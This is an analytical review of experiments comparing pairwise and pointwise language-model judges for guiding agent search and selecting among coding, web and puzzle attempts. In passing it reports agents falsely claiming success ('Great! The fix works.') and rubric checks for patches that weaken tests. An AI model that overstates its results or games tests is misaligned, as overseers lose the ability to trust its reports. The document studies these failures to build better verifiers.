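With only 100 puzzles, sampling error is large. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 17-point gap between the judge and the rule has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The judge probably did better than this rule, but its true advantage could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The judge's 14-point lead over DFSDT is only just outside the margin, and the 3-point gap between DFSDT and the rule is too small to distinguish from chance.

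The comparison is even less certain because the judge's lead over the rule may depend partly on the prompt's wording. The fuller prompt describes the model as an expert in recognising the better attempt and explains that both candidates try to handle the task with function calls. The simpler one contains only an instruction to choose the answer that is closer to success. The result was 43% with the fuller prompt and 36% with the simpler one, though the difference may be due to chance. With the simpler prompt, the judge leads the rule by 10 points, which is within sampling error.

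Ye and colleagues also give two different success rates for K = 50, 43% and 48%. They may have run that setting twice, as a 5-point difference would fit the sampling error. Or the main result of 43% may have come from K = 100, in which case the stated setting is wrong and the rule may have run with a different K from the judge. Either way, the judge's success rate is well above the rule's.

A bigger problem is that they tested only one rule, numerical distance, and it is a weak one. A Game of 24 puzzle allows at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences. A program can check them all almost instantly and mark every step from which 24 is still reachable. A search guided by that rule would solve every solvable puzzle. So the experiment shows that numerical distance is a poor guide, but it gives little evidence about rules in general. Judges matter more on tasks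 where nobody can write such a check.

Ye and colleagues also don't report the judge's pairwise accuracy, so it's unclear how often GPT-3.5 recognised a promising failure like the one above. RaDAgent solved 82% of the puzzles with GPT-4 as both agent and judge, 71% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 15% with Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not repeat the replacement test with any of these models. A stronger model would reach 24 more often under either measure, so the gap between the two measures could grow or shrink.

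The tree search with ratings bears on whether the judge needs to be pairwise, because its model is a pointwise judge that rates each step on its own. With 100 simulations per step, it solved 40% of the puzzles, three fewer puzzles than RaDAgent. Pairwise comparison may have made the search more efficient, since RaDAgent needed only 20 attempts per puzzle. But the two methods also differ in how they choose where to explore, so we can't isolate the effect of the format from these results. The results are consistent with the idea that the model's understanding of the puzzle matters more than whether it is shown one attempt or two.

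### ToolBench and WebShop

Ye and colleagues also tested RaDAgent on 500 requests from ToolBench, which an agent has to handle by calling online services. It had a pass rate of 61.9%, compared with 50.2% for DFSDT. The larger sample makes this lead much more reliable than the one on Game of 24, but they did not test a handcrafted rule on ToolBench.

An experiment on ToolBench tested whether Elo scores track success. The scores of all attempts were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and divided into ten intervals. The pass rate rose steadily from the lowest interval to the highest.

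When one attempt gains Elo points, another attempt at the same request loses as many, so the attempts at each request average zero, however hard it is. Ye and colleagues' suggestion that a low score may mean a hard request therefore doesn't follow. This also makes the curve more informative than their reading suggests, since a steady rise would be expected if the judge were separating better attempts from worse ones within each request.

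However, the curve is only as reliable as the pass verdicts. Ye and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of requests that an agent completes, but they do not say who or what decides this. Many of the requests have no fixed answer that a program could check against, so a language model may well have made the decision. If so, the evidence is partly circular, because two models can agree by making the same mistake, such as accepting an agent's false claim of success.

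In a related test, a model ranked the answers of several methods by pairwise comparison. RaDAgent's chosen attempts had an average rank of 2.19, where lower is better, and DFSDT's had 2.91. When Ye and colleagues picked one of RaDAgent's attempts at random, the average rank was 3.24, worse than DFSDT. On this evidence, RaDAgent's advantage came from how it chose its final attempt, which is the reverse of the likely pattern in Game of 24. But the test used one model's pairwise preferences to check another's, so it favours selection by Elo.

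The gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop, was small, with a score of 59.4 compared with 57.3 for DFSDT and 56.2 for a single attempt with no search. The score measures how closely the attributes of the chosen item match those of the item a person bought. Ye and colleagues attribute the small gain to this measure, because several products may satisfy a request while only one counts as the reference. If that person had bought a different cereal with a character on the box at the same lowest price, an agent that bought the Cocoa Puffs would lose points even though its purchase also met the request.

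This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a handcrafted measure understated the judge's benefit. But the gain would also be small if the judge were bad at telling which product fits a request. Having people rate the purchases directly would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Choosing where to restart a coding agent

Later experiments put judges into other kinds of search, though few of those judges are pairwise. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found that a handcrafted rule did better than a judge. Their method saves a coding agent's trajectories. After the first attempt, each new run has an even chance of starting from scratch or resuming from a step in a saved trajectory.

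The rule for choosing that step has three parts:

- It discards trajectories whose final code breaks tests that passed before.
- It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had looked at, and favours groups with few steps.
- Within a group, it favours steps where the agent wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these are the difficult decisions.

On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the method solved between 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points more than starting every attempt from scratch, and it cost 11% to 17% less. In a comparison on 50 of those problems, the method solved 60% when the rule chose the step, 56% when the step was chosen at random, and 54% when a language-model judge chose it. The judge also raised the average cost per problem from $1.52 to $3.31, because a model had to read the trajectory and rate its steps.

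The rule and the judge differed by only three problems, which is well within chance. The judge was also pointwise. It rated each step from 0 to 1, and the program chose steps with probability proportional to e^(rating), which gave the ratings very little influence. A step rated 0.9 was only 1.35 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 0.6, and a step rated 1 was only 2.7 times as likely as one rated 0. The program applied the same formula to the number of paragraphs, which varied much more, so a step with five paragraphs was about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with two in the same group.

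So the variant that used the judge probably selected almost at random, however good the judge's ratings were. The experiment is good evidence that this use of a judge wasted money. It doesn't show that a judge would do worse than the rule if its ratings influenced selection about as much as the rule did, and it didn't test pairwise judging.

### Choosing the next tool

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, used comparisons to train a model that chooses an agent's next tool call. They first looked at points where agents had tried different tools in the same situation. At 49% of these points, the tool the agent's model preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative. Mistakes were also hard to undo, since going back one step failed to rescue 95% of failed trajectories and going back four steps failed to rescue 76%.

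The value model estimates the probability that a task will succeed if the agent makes a particular tool call next. It learns from pairs of alternative calls, which come from three sources. The first is past trajectories that reached similar situations, labelled with their observed success rates. The second is a simulator built from records of which tools tend to follow which. The third is a language model that is given two possible calls side by side and predicts how the task would continue after each and whether it would succeed. Training penalises errors in the estimated difference between the two calls as well as errors in each estimate.

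However, pairs are used only in training. When the agent is working, it proposes three calls, the value model scores each one separately, and the program executes the highest-scoring call. The value model is therefore a pointwise judge during search, although it was trained to make distinctions that matter in a comparison.

Across three benchmarks and two agent models, the full system had an average success rate of 49.7%. Li and colleagues then removed parts of it:

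| Removed part | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Penalty for errors in the difference between calls | 41.9% |
| Alternative calls (only one proposed per step) | 42.8% |
| Language model's comparisons | 43.9% |
| Pairs from past trajectories | 39.6% |
| Pairs from the simulator | 38.6% |

Training on differences clearly helped. The language model's comparisons also helped, but less than either of the other two sources, which both rely on recorded behaviour. The experiment therefore gives more support to combining a judge's comparisons with handcrafted statistics than to replacing one with the other.

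The success rate is itself based on GPT-4o's judgments, and it counts partly completed tasks as successes. Li and colleagues also report a handcrafted score for how well the agent's tools matched a successful reference. Removing the penalty on differences lowered this score too, from 60.5 to 54.9. The value model was much less reliable on long tasks. The correlation between estimated and observed differences was 0.90 on a benchmark with about three calls per task, but only 0.31 on one with more than 13.

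### Scoring alternatives together

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) isolated the effect of comparison more directly. Its agent operates a desktop computer and searches over possible actions, expanding up to five at a time. A model sees the result of each action and scores it between −1 and 1. In one version the model scores all the alternatives in a single judgement, and in the other it scores each separately, with the rest of the search unchanged.

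The agent solved 64.3% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark when the judge scored candidate actions together, and 58.0% when it scored them separately. The judge may receive five actions at once, so the comparison is not strictly pairwise. The difference is about 23 of roughly 360 tasks, which is suggestive but close to what chance could produce in single runs.

Changing how the same system passes scores back to earlier steps had a larger effect. Tang, Chen and Lan normally give each step the best score found among its continuations. When they used the average instead, success fell to 45.4%, because bad continuations lowered the scores of steps that also led to a good one. RaDAgent uses a weighted average, which lies between these two methods and moves towards the best score as its temperature falls. As with the ratings in *SWE-Replay*, how a search uses a judge's scores can matter more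 than how the judge produces them.

### Pairwise judges that steer a search

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses a pairwise judge to improve a pool of candidate solutions to programming problems. In each round, the judge compares every candidate with four others chosen at random, a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into scores, and the lowest-scoring quarter is dropped. The judge also writes a short reason for each verdict, which the model uses as feedback when it revises candidates, so the comparisons affect both which candidates are revised and how.

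*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) compares searches with and without a pairwise judge. In each search, a model repeatedly edits a coding agent's program to improve it, and each edited version can become the starting point for further edits. The judge compares the source code of two versions and never sees a benchmark task or a trajectory, so the experiment tests how well pairwise comparisons of programs, rather than trajectories, guide a search.

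The handcrafted measure is the version's score on 50 benchmark tasks. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, that test cost about $6, and one comparison by the judge cost about 4 cents. The judge supplements the test scores, and the search can build on a promising version before its test has finished.

With the judge, the search produced an agent that solved 35.1% of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 29.8% without it. Three more searches with the judge gave results between 32.0% and 35.6%, all higher than the result without it, but Fu and colleagues report only one search without the judge.

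Their Terminal-Bench results separate the effect of the final choice from that of the search more clearly. In the run with the judge, the top-scoring version solved 19 of the 50 tasks, and the version the judge preferred solved 18. On the full benchmark, averaged over three evaluations, the judge's preferred version solved 36.7%, while the top-scoring version solved 28.1%, slightly less than the original agent's 29.2%. The judge had flagged from the code that the top-scoring version's main new feature was switched off by default and "likely does nothing on default runs".

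In the search without a judge, the version with the best test score solved 29.2%. That search may have failed to find a better agent, or found one without recognising it. The judge's benefit to the final choice is therefore clearer than its benefit to exploration.

The judge's ranking of 50 program versions correlated more strongly with their benchmark scores when it received the complete files (0.68) than when it received only the changes to each program (0.40). Judging every pair in both orders roughly doubled the cost but barely changed these correlations, to 0.67 and 0.43 respectively.

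A weaker judge guided the search nearly as well as a stronger one but was worse at making the final choice. On Terminal-Bench, rankings by GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 correlated almost equally well with the full scores (0.71 and 0.72). But among each judge's five highest-ranked versions, GPT-5.4 ordered every pair correctly, while GPT-5 ordered half correctly, no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues suggest using a cheap judge for most of the search and a stronger one to order the leading candidates.

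## Experiments on choosing a finished attempt by comparing or by scoring

Once an agent has finished all its attempts, different selectors can choose from the same pool, so any difference in success comes from the selector alone. In a search, the difference may also come from how earlier choices affected later attempts. Best-of-N selection is therefore a cleaner test of whether a judge does better when it sees two attempts together. But most studies that compare the two methods also change other things. The comparing judge usually rates each attempt more often, and it sometimes has a finer scale.

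### The same ten-point scale in both formats

Singh and colleagues had a model write 8 or 16 solutions to a problem and then judge its own work. In the pointwise version, the model rated each solution once from 1 to 10, and the program submitted the solution with the highest rating. In the pairwise version, the model saw two solutions in one prompt and rated both on the same scale. For 16 solutions, the program ran 16, 32 or 48 comparisons on a Swiss schedule. With 16 solutions per problem, comparing beat scoring by these margins, in percentage points:

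| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 165 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 279 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Each programming gain amounts to between 11 and 24 problems. The mathematics gains look similar but come from only three and two problems.

The test closest to agent work used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues. A coding agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue, and the same model judged them. Submitting the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing a patch by scoring resolved 28.3%, and choosing one by comparing resolved 33.3%. The judge received only the issue and the patches, not the trajectories that produced them.

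Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same total number of model calls. With 64 calls, the pairwise version could use 16 to write solutions and 48 to compare them, while the pointwise version used 32 to write solutions and 32 to score each one once. On the programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% with comparisons and 33% with scores, so having twice as many solutions to choose from didn't make up for weaker selection.

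The comparison is uneven because the pairwise version rates each solution more often. Each comparison rates two solutions, so 48 comparisons give each of the 16 solutions six ratings on average, while the pointwise version gives each solution one. Averaging several ratings reduces noise and breaks ties in either format. Singh and colleagues did not score the same solution several times on its own, so their results don't show how much of the pairwise version's lead came from the extra ratings.

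The paper's explanation is that isolated scores lack a common scale, since only differences in strength matter in the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is loose, because the prompt defined the scale: 10 meant correct and robust, 5 borderline and 1 incorrect. But the judge used the scale badly. On one problem it failed to separate the solutions, giving 12 of the 16 a 10 when only 4 were correct. The program then submitted one that was too slow for large inputs, while comparisons led to a correct and faster one. On another problem the judge ranked the solutions wrongly, giving the only correct one an 8 and a wrong one a 10, yet the correct solution came out on top in the comparisons.

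### How much of the gap comes from ties

The SWE-bench Lite results suggest that ties strongly affected pointwise selection. Singh and colleagues print the pointwise ranking of the patches for five issues, and each ranking consists of stretches of ascending patch numbers. One is 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, then 4, then 2. Sorting by score produces this kind of order when tied items keep their original positions. The judge probably gave six of these eight patches the same top rating, and the program submitted the first of them. If that was typical, pointwise selection often amounted to taking an early patch, which would explain why it gained only 2 points over always taking the first.

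For one of the five issues, two patches added the same check to a plotting library, but one failed to indent the line after the check, so the file would not run. The pointwise method submitted the broken patch, while comparison picked the working one, probably because the indentation was the only real difference between them.

Comparing can also mislead a judge. On an issue in the web framework Django, the pairwise method chose a long patch that edited two files and broke something else, while the pointwise method chose a short, correct fix. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complex patch can look more thorough next to a simple one. But the short patch came first in a run of five in the pointwise ranking, so the pointwise choice may have been luck.

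*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect of ties directly, though on chatbot answers rather than agents. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two. Scoring tied 59.8% of the pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. Comparing tied 3.9%. With each tie counted as half, agreement with the reference labels was 60.5% for scoring and 80.6% for comparing.

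Most of that gain came from pairs that had tied under scoring. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer was better according to the reference labels, and GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two. So the model could tell apart answers that it had scored equally. On pairs that did not tie, the difference was much smaller, with scoring right 75.2% of the time and comparing right 81.1%.

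Landesberg also ran a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair and counting the tokens each method used. In this test, comparing answers did worse than scoring them, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A gain on isolated pairs is therefore weak evidence that comparing works better for a larger pool with a fixed token budget.

### Reading more from each judgement

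Ties can also be broken without a comparison. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it might write. Suppose a judge gives 16 a probability of 0.5, 15 a probability of 0.3 and 18 a probability of 0.2. It is most likely to write 16, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 16.1, and a second attempt that also gets a written 16 will almost never have exactly the same average. *TrustJudge* uses such an average for answers that a judge scores one at a time.

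Kwok and colleagues combine it with pairwise prompts. They kept two trajectories in each prompt and varied three other things, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and Terminal-Bench as the source of mixed pairs:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From one score token to the probabilities of 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From one evaluation to an average of 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
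| From a single criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the trajectory meets every requirement of the task, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain signs of failure. A judge that wrote a single score tied on 26.7% of comparisons, or 5.5% after 16 evaluations, while the weighted average never tied.

These accuracies count a comparison as correct only if the successful trajectory gets the higher score. Ties therefore count as errors, which favors methods that avoid them. Kwok and colleagues also report tie rates for GPT-5.5, so its accuracy can be recalculated with each tie worth one half. When GPT-5.5 wrote whole-number scores from 1 to 10, it was right on 74.9% of pairs and tied on 10.9%. In a second version, Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied the score probabilities, which gave 80.1% accuracy with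 no ties. With half credit for ties, the first version reaches 80.4%. After 16 evaluations, the two figures are 81.6% and 81.2%. On these pairs, the finer score was no more accurate than whole-number scores with ties broken by a coin toss.

Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion. They divided the average gap between the scores of successful and failed trajectories by the spread of that gap. Moving from one score token to 20 raised this ratio only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that would raise accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.8%, so most of the 4.4-point gain in the table is probably due to how ties are counted.

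The finer score can be informative, though, as the slow database query shows. The agent had to speed up the query without changing its output. In the successful trajectory, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed trajectory, it stopped waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and used the copy's output as its reference. It never tested the new query against the original on the real database, and the new query failed the hidden test. The judge usually mentioned this omission in its reasoning but described it as a minor flaw and gave both trajectories the same score.

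Over 100 evaluations, the three ways of scoring gave these results:

| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Weighted average, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities, and the longer scale added less. The coarse judge never picked the failed trajectory, so it is the better tool when a person can inspect the ties. The weighted average is better for a program that must submit something after one evaluation. More evaluations would also help the coarse judge. If it gives a verdict 12% of the time, 16 evaluations would produce at least one verdict in 87% of cases, and that verdict would be right if the judge's record held.

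A method that never ties may still separate attempts by only tiny margins. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines the scores that Kwok and colleagues' method, with a newer judge, gave to 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The formula may cause some of this clustering, because even the best possible trajectory earns only 0.73 of a win against the worst. But when the leading attempts are so close, a little noise can change which one the program submits.

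### Separating comparison from extra computation

Kwok and colleagues also ran the main approaches side by side. N is the number of attempts per task.

| Method | Judge calls | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | none | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Each attempt scored alone | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Pairs, method of Singh and colleagues | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
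| Pairs, method of Kwok and colleagues | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Scoring each attempt once produced more than half of the best improvement on every benchmark, and about two-thirds on SWE-bench Lite and AIME, a mathematics contest. Comparing attempts, with three times as many calls, added another 1.3 points on SWE-bench Lite, 2.7 on AIME and 9.8 on HMMT. The gain on SWE-bench Lite is only about four issues out of 300, well below the 5 points Singh and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The method of Kwok and colleagues did better still on two of the three benchmarks with fewer calls, but it changes both the scores and the schedule, so the table can't show which change helped.

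Adding comparisons brings diminishing returns. With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task and a weaker agent, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Kwok and colleagues' smallest schedule used 2,570 comparisons across the benchmark and reached 65.8%. Comparing every pair took 13,111 comparisons and reached 67.4%, so the smallest schedule achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain with about a fifth of the comparisons.

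Training in one format also doesn't seem to explain the advantage of comparing. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge them, one by scoring and the other by comparing. The copy that compared did 6.5 to 7.3 points better on three programming benchmarks. But it again rated each solution several times, while the copy that scored rated each once.

None of these best-of-N experiments isolates the effect of comparing. That would require scoring each attempt alone with weighted averages, as many times as it appears in comparisons, and then measuring the effect of adding a rival to the prompt. *Agent Alpha* comes closer, since it scored up to five actions either together or separately during a search. A training experiment on the simulated game LunarLander also tests comparing against scoring. Landesberg's tied pairs are good evidence that comparing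 can reveal preferences that separate scores hide, but it is still unknown how large the advantage would be over repeated, finer scores.

### Why repetition stops helping

Taking the majority of repeated judgements reduces random error but not systematic error. For any given pair, the judge has some probability q of preferring the successful trajectory on each run. On the database query, q was 0.77, so a majority of 15 runs would be right about 99% of the time. If a pair has a misleading feature, such as a confident false claim of success, q might be 0.3. A majority of 15 runs would then be right only 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run.

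As the number of runs grows, accuracy therefore approaches the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct trajectory more often than not. Kwok and colleagues' accuracy of 77.5% after 16 evaluations suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the failed trajectory on more than a fifth of the pairs, and more runs would not correct those errors.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated votes on the same pair. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of chatbot answers chosen to trick judges. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models; a correlation of 1 would mean that the votes on each pair were either all right or all wrong. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. MiniMax's models had lower correlations,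 around 0.7, but still gained little from extra votes.

Yang and colleagues then used two formulas to predict the accuracy of each group of votes. The formula that treated votes as independent was typically off by 8 points on LLMBar, while the one that gave every pair its own q was typically off by less than 1 point.

Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label short texts and found that their combined votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

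A judge tends to favor the same attempt unless it is given different information or asked a different question. Separate criteria may change its preference, because a judge that misses an error when asked whether the task is complete may find it when asked to look for errors in the logs. But using three criteria also means running three evaluations, so some of the gain that Kwok and colleagues found may come from repetition.

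### How much of the possible gain selection captures

The oracle ceiling makes it possible to say how much a selector achieved out of what was available:

share captured = (selected − single attempt) / (ceiling − single attempt)

For a pool of two attempts, this share can be calculated from the pairwise accuracy a. The gain is m(a − ½), and a perfect judge would gain m/2, so the share is 2a − 1. A judge with 78% accuracy therefore achieves only 56% of the possible gain.

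*Time to REFLECT* (2026) finds that judges of research agents are less accurate when they pick one sound run from a pool with four to seven faulty ones than when they see a single pair, and that the drop is largest when they compare long trajectories.

The results for agents vary widely:

| Pool of attempts | Single attempt | Selected | Ceiling | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
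| SWE-bench Verified, one from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| BrowseComp, three by Nemotron 3.5 Super | 71.5% | 79.8% | about 83.4% | about 70% |

The first two rows come from Kwok and colleagues. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the judge gained about three tasks out of a possible eight. One task more or fewer would change that share by 12 points.

The SWE-bench Verified result is weaker than it looks because the 76.1% baseline is what picking among the three models at random would score on average. A developer who knew which model was strongest could always submit the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, which gives 76.8%. The judge beat that by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 issues, and closed 18% of the remaining gap. Using Claude Opus 4.5 alone also takes only one attempt per issue, while the judge needs three attempts and the comparisons between them.

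The BrowseComp row comes from another team's use of the method, reported in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Nemotron 3.5 Super, the larger of the two new language models described in the paper, judged its own attempts. It compared each pair in both orders under each of the three criteria, for six evaluations per pair.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
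| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 9.2 (from 62.7% to 71.9%) |
| DeepSWE | 5 | 9.9 (from 24.6% to 34.5%) |
| BrowseComp, 400 questions | 3 | 8.3 (from 71.5% to 79.8%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 3 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 1.1 |

These results show that the method works outside the group that developed it, and that a model can usefully select among its own attempts. They don't show whether comparing attempts works better than scoring them, because NVIDIA did not test a pointwise judge. The gain on Terminal-Bench is nearly three times what Kwok and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 agent already succeeded on 83% of single attempts, which left less room for improvement.

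NVIDIA's gains on the three SWE-bench sets are small, like Kwok and colleagues' gain on SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA reports the share captured only for BrowseComp, so it's unclear whether its judge chose badly on the SWE-bench sets or had few mixed pools to choose from. The 84.4% ceiling for Kwok and colleagues' pool shows that their judge missed successful patches on about 6% of the issues.

BrowseComp may also be an easy case for selection. Its questions require long web searches but have short answers, so the program could simply submit an answer that two of the three attempts agree on. NVIDIA does not report how well that rule would have done.

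## Experiments that set judges against tests for code

Judges and handcrafted measures can be more closely matched in software than in most agent work, because a program can run a patch and record what it does. But a selector choosing between patches cannot use the benchmark's tests for whether a patch succeeded.

### Hidden tests and available tests

A patch succeeds in SWE-bench Verified if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the regression tests, which already passed. The agent sees neither set, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests are the ground truth, so a selector that could run them would reach the oracle ceiling.

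A developer with a new bug has no such tests. A selector can run the project's existing tests, which show whether a patch breaks old behaviour but usually not whether it fixes the issue. It can also have a model write new tests from the issue text, though these may be poor. A fair experiment would compare a judge with these weaker tests.

### Two selectors that level off together

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared judges with tests on SWE-bench Verified. Its coding agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt each. With 26 attempts per task, it solved 64.4% at least once.

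For the test-based selector, they trained a second agent to explore the repository and write a script of ten tests for the issue. A patch scored one point for each test it passed, but zero if another patch did better on the project's regression tests. For the model verifier, they trained a smaller model on successful and failed trajectories to answer yes or no to whether an attempt was correct. Its score is

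P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where the two probabilities are those the model assigns to each answer. Both selectors improved quickly with the first few attempts and then levelled off.

| Selector, 26 attempts | Tasks solved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Tests, with the verifier breaking ties | 49.8% | 51% |
| The same, after the verifier removes weak candidates | 51.0% | 55% |

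The combination adds the verifier's score to the number of tests passed. Because that number is always whole and the verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can only decide between patches that pass the same number of tests. Breaking ties this way scored 6.1 points higher than using tests alone. Letting the verifier discard its lowest-rated candidates first added another 1.2 points, or about six tasks. So most of the benefit came from ranking patches by tests, the handcrafted measure, and using the verifier as a judge to break ties.

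Extra tests also helped more than extra attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the combined result was 47.6%. Five more attempts per task raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

### Why each selector stops improving

For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patch from the top-ranked incorrect one. Many of the others either passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug, or failed on the reference solution because they had bugs themselves.

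Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if it passes a wrong patch and fails a correct one. Toxic tests were rare, but for a small share of problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests. One toxic test in ten can cancel out the only test that favors the correct patch, leaving the two patches tied. If no other test distinguishes the patches, the wrong one wins.

The verifier relied too much on what the agent wrote about its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the final patch, it solved 37.6% of the tasks instead of 42.8%, although the patch alone determines whether the hidden tests pass. They also used the model's attention weights to find which passages most influenced one wrong verdict. The top two were the agent's own summaries, one of which began "Great! The fix works."

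This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A trajectory also contains evidence such as error messages and the output of tests that the agent ran, and a verifier should do worse without that evidence. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what caused a verdict. It is safer to conclude that the trajectory helps on average but sometimes misleads the verifier.

Because this verifier scores one trajectory at a time, its results don't measure how well a pairwise judge would do. The findings about tests still apply, since weak and toxic tests cause the same ties and errors whatever the judge's format. A pairwise judge also suits tie-breaking, because it only has to compare the few patches that pass the same number of tests. It would probably share some of the verifier's bias toward confident summaries. If both agents claim success, the claims may cancel out and leave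 the judge to compare the code. But if only the agent with the wrong patch claims success, seeing the two trajectories side by side could make the false claim more persuasive.

### Rubrics written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the judge knowledge of the project instead of the agent's claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the repository and wrote a list of criteria for the issue. The criteria covered whether the patch made small edits in the right place, did what the issue asked, avoided tricks such as weakening tests, and would run properly. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then read each patch, without running it, and marked every criterion as met or not. A patch's score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight.

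The researchers drew 16 attempts per task from each of two coding agents and tried several selectors on the same patches:

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 scoring each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
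| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle ceiling | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the generated tests by 7.0 and 5.2 points, and direct scoring by 3.5 and 4.0. The tests did barely better than a text-matching rule that picks the most typical patch and needs no model.

Tests did poorly here, but Raghavendra and colleagues used them in a weaker form than Jain and colleagues did. They scored patches with a single generated test file and don't describe regression tests or a judge to break ties. They also didn't try combining rubrics with tests, which would be the natural next step after the 51% result.

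The models that wrote and applied the rubrics were also much stronger than the agents they judged. According to OpenAI, leading models were already solving 75% to 81% of this benchmark, so a developer with access to one could have asked it to fix the issue. The experiment is better evidence about using a strong model's knowledge to train a weak model or select among its attempts than about choosing among a strong agent's own attempts.

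Some patches that passed the hidden tests still lost marks on the rubrics. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classed 54% of these objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the rubric, such as demanding one particular fix. However, GPT-5 had also graded the patches against the rubrics, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Human engineers would have to review the objections before the 54% could count as evidence that grading with rubrics reveals bugs that tests miss.

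### Predicting test results by reading

Running tests requires a working copy of each project with all its dependencies, which can be hard to build. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the test outcome instead. The model reads the patch and the test code, then writes a predicted test report that ends with a pass or a fail. They ran the model three times on each patch and averaged the verdicts.

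With eight attempts per task, this raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% and another earlier verifier 59.6%.

This comparison heavily favours the simulator. Its input included the hidden tests and the reference patch, while R2E-Gym's verifier had only the task, the trajectory and the agent's patch. Part of the simulator's lead of almost 9 points therefore comes from seeing the answer. When selecting a patch for a new bug, there is no answer to give the model, and if the real tests and a working environment are available, the tests can be run instead. The method is useful for training on old issues in projects that are hard to build.

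Even with the answer in view, the version that selected patches agreed with real test runs only 75.4% of the time, and a larger version agreed 77.0% of the time. In a smaller trial, written reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

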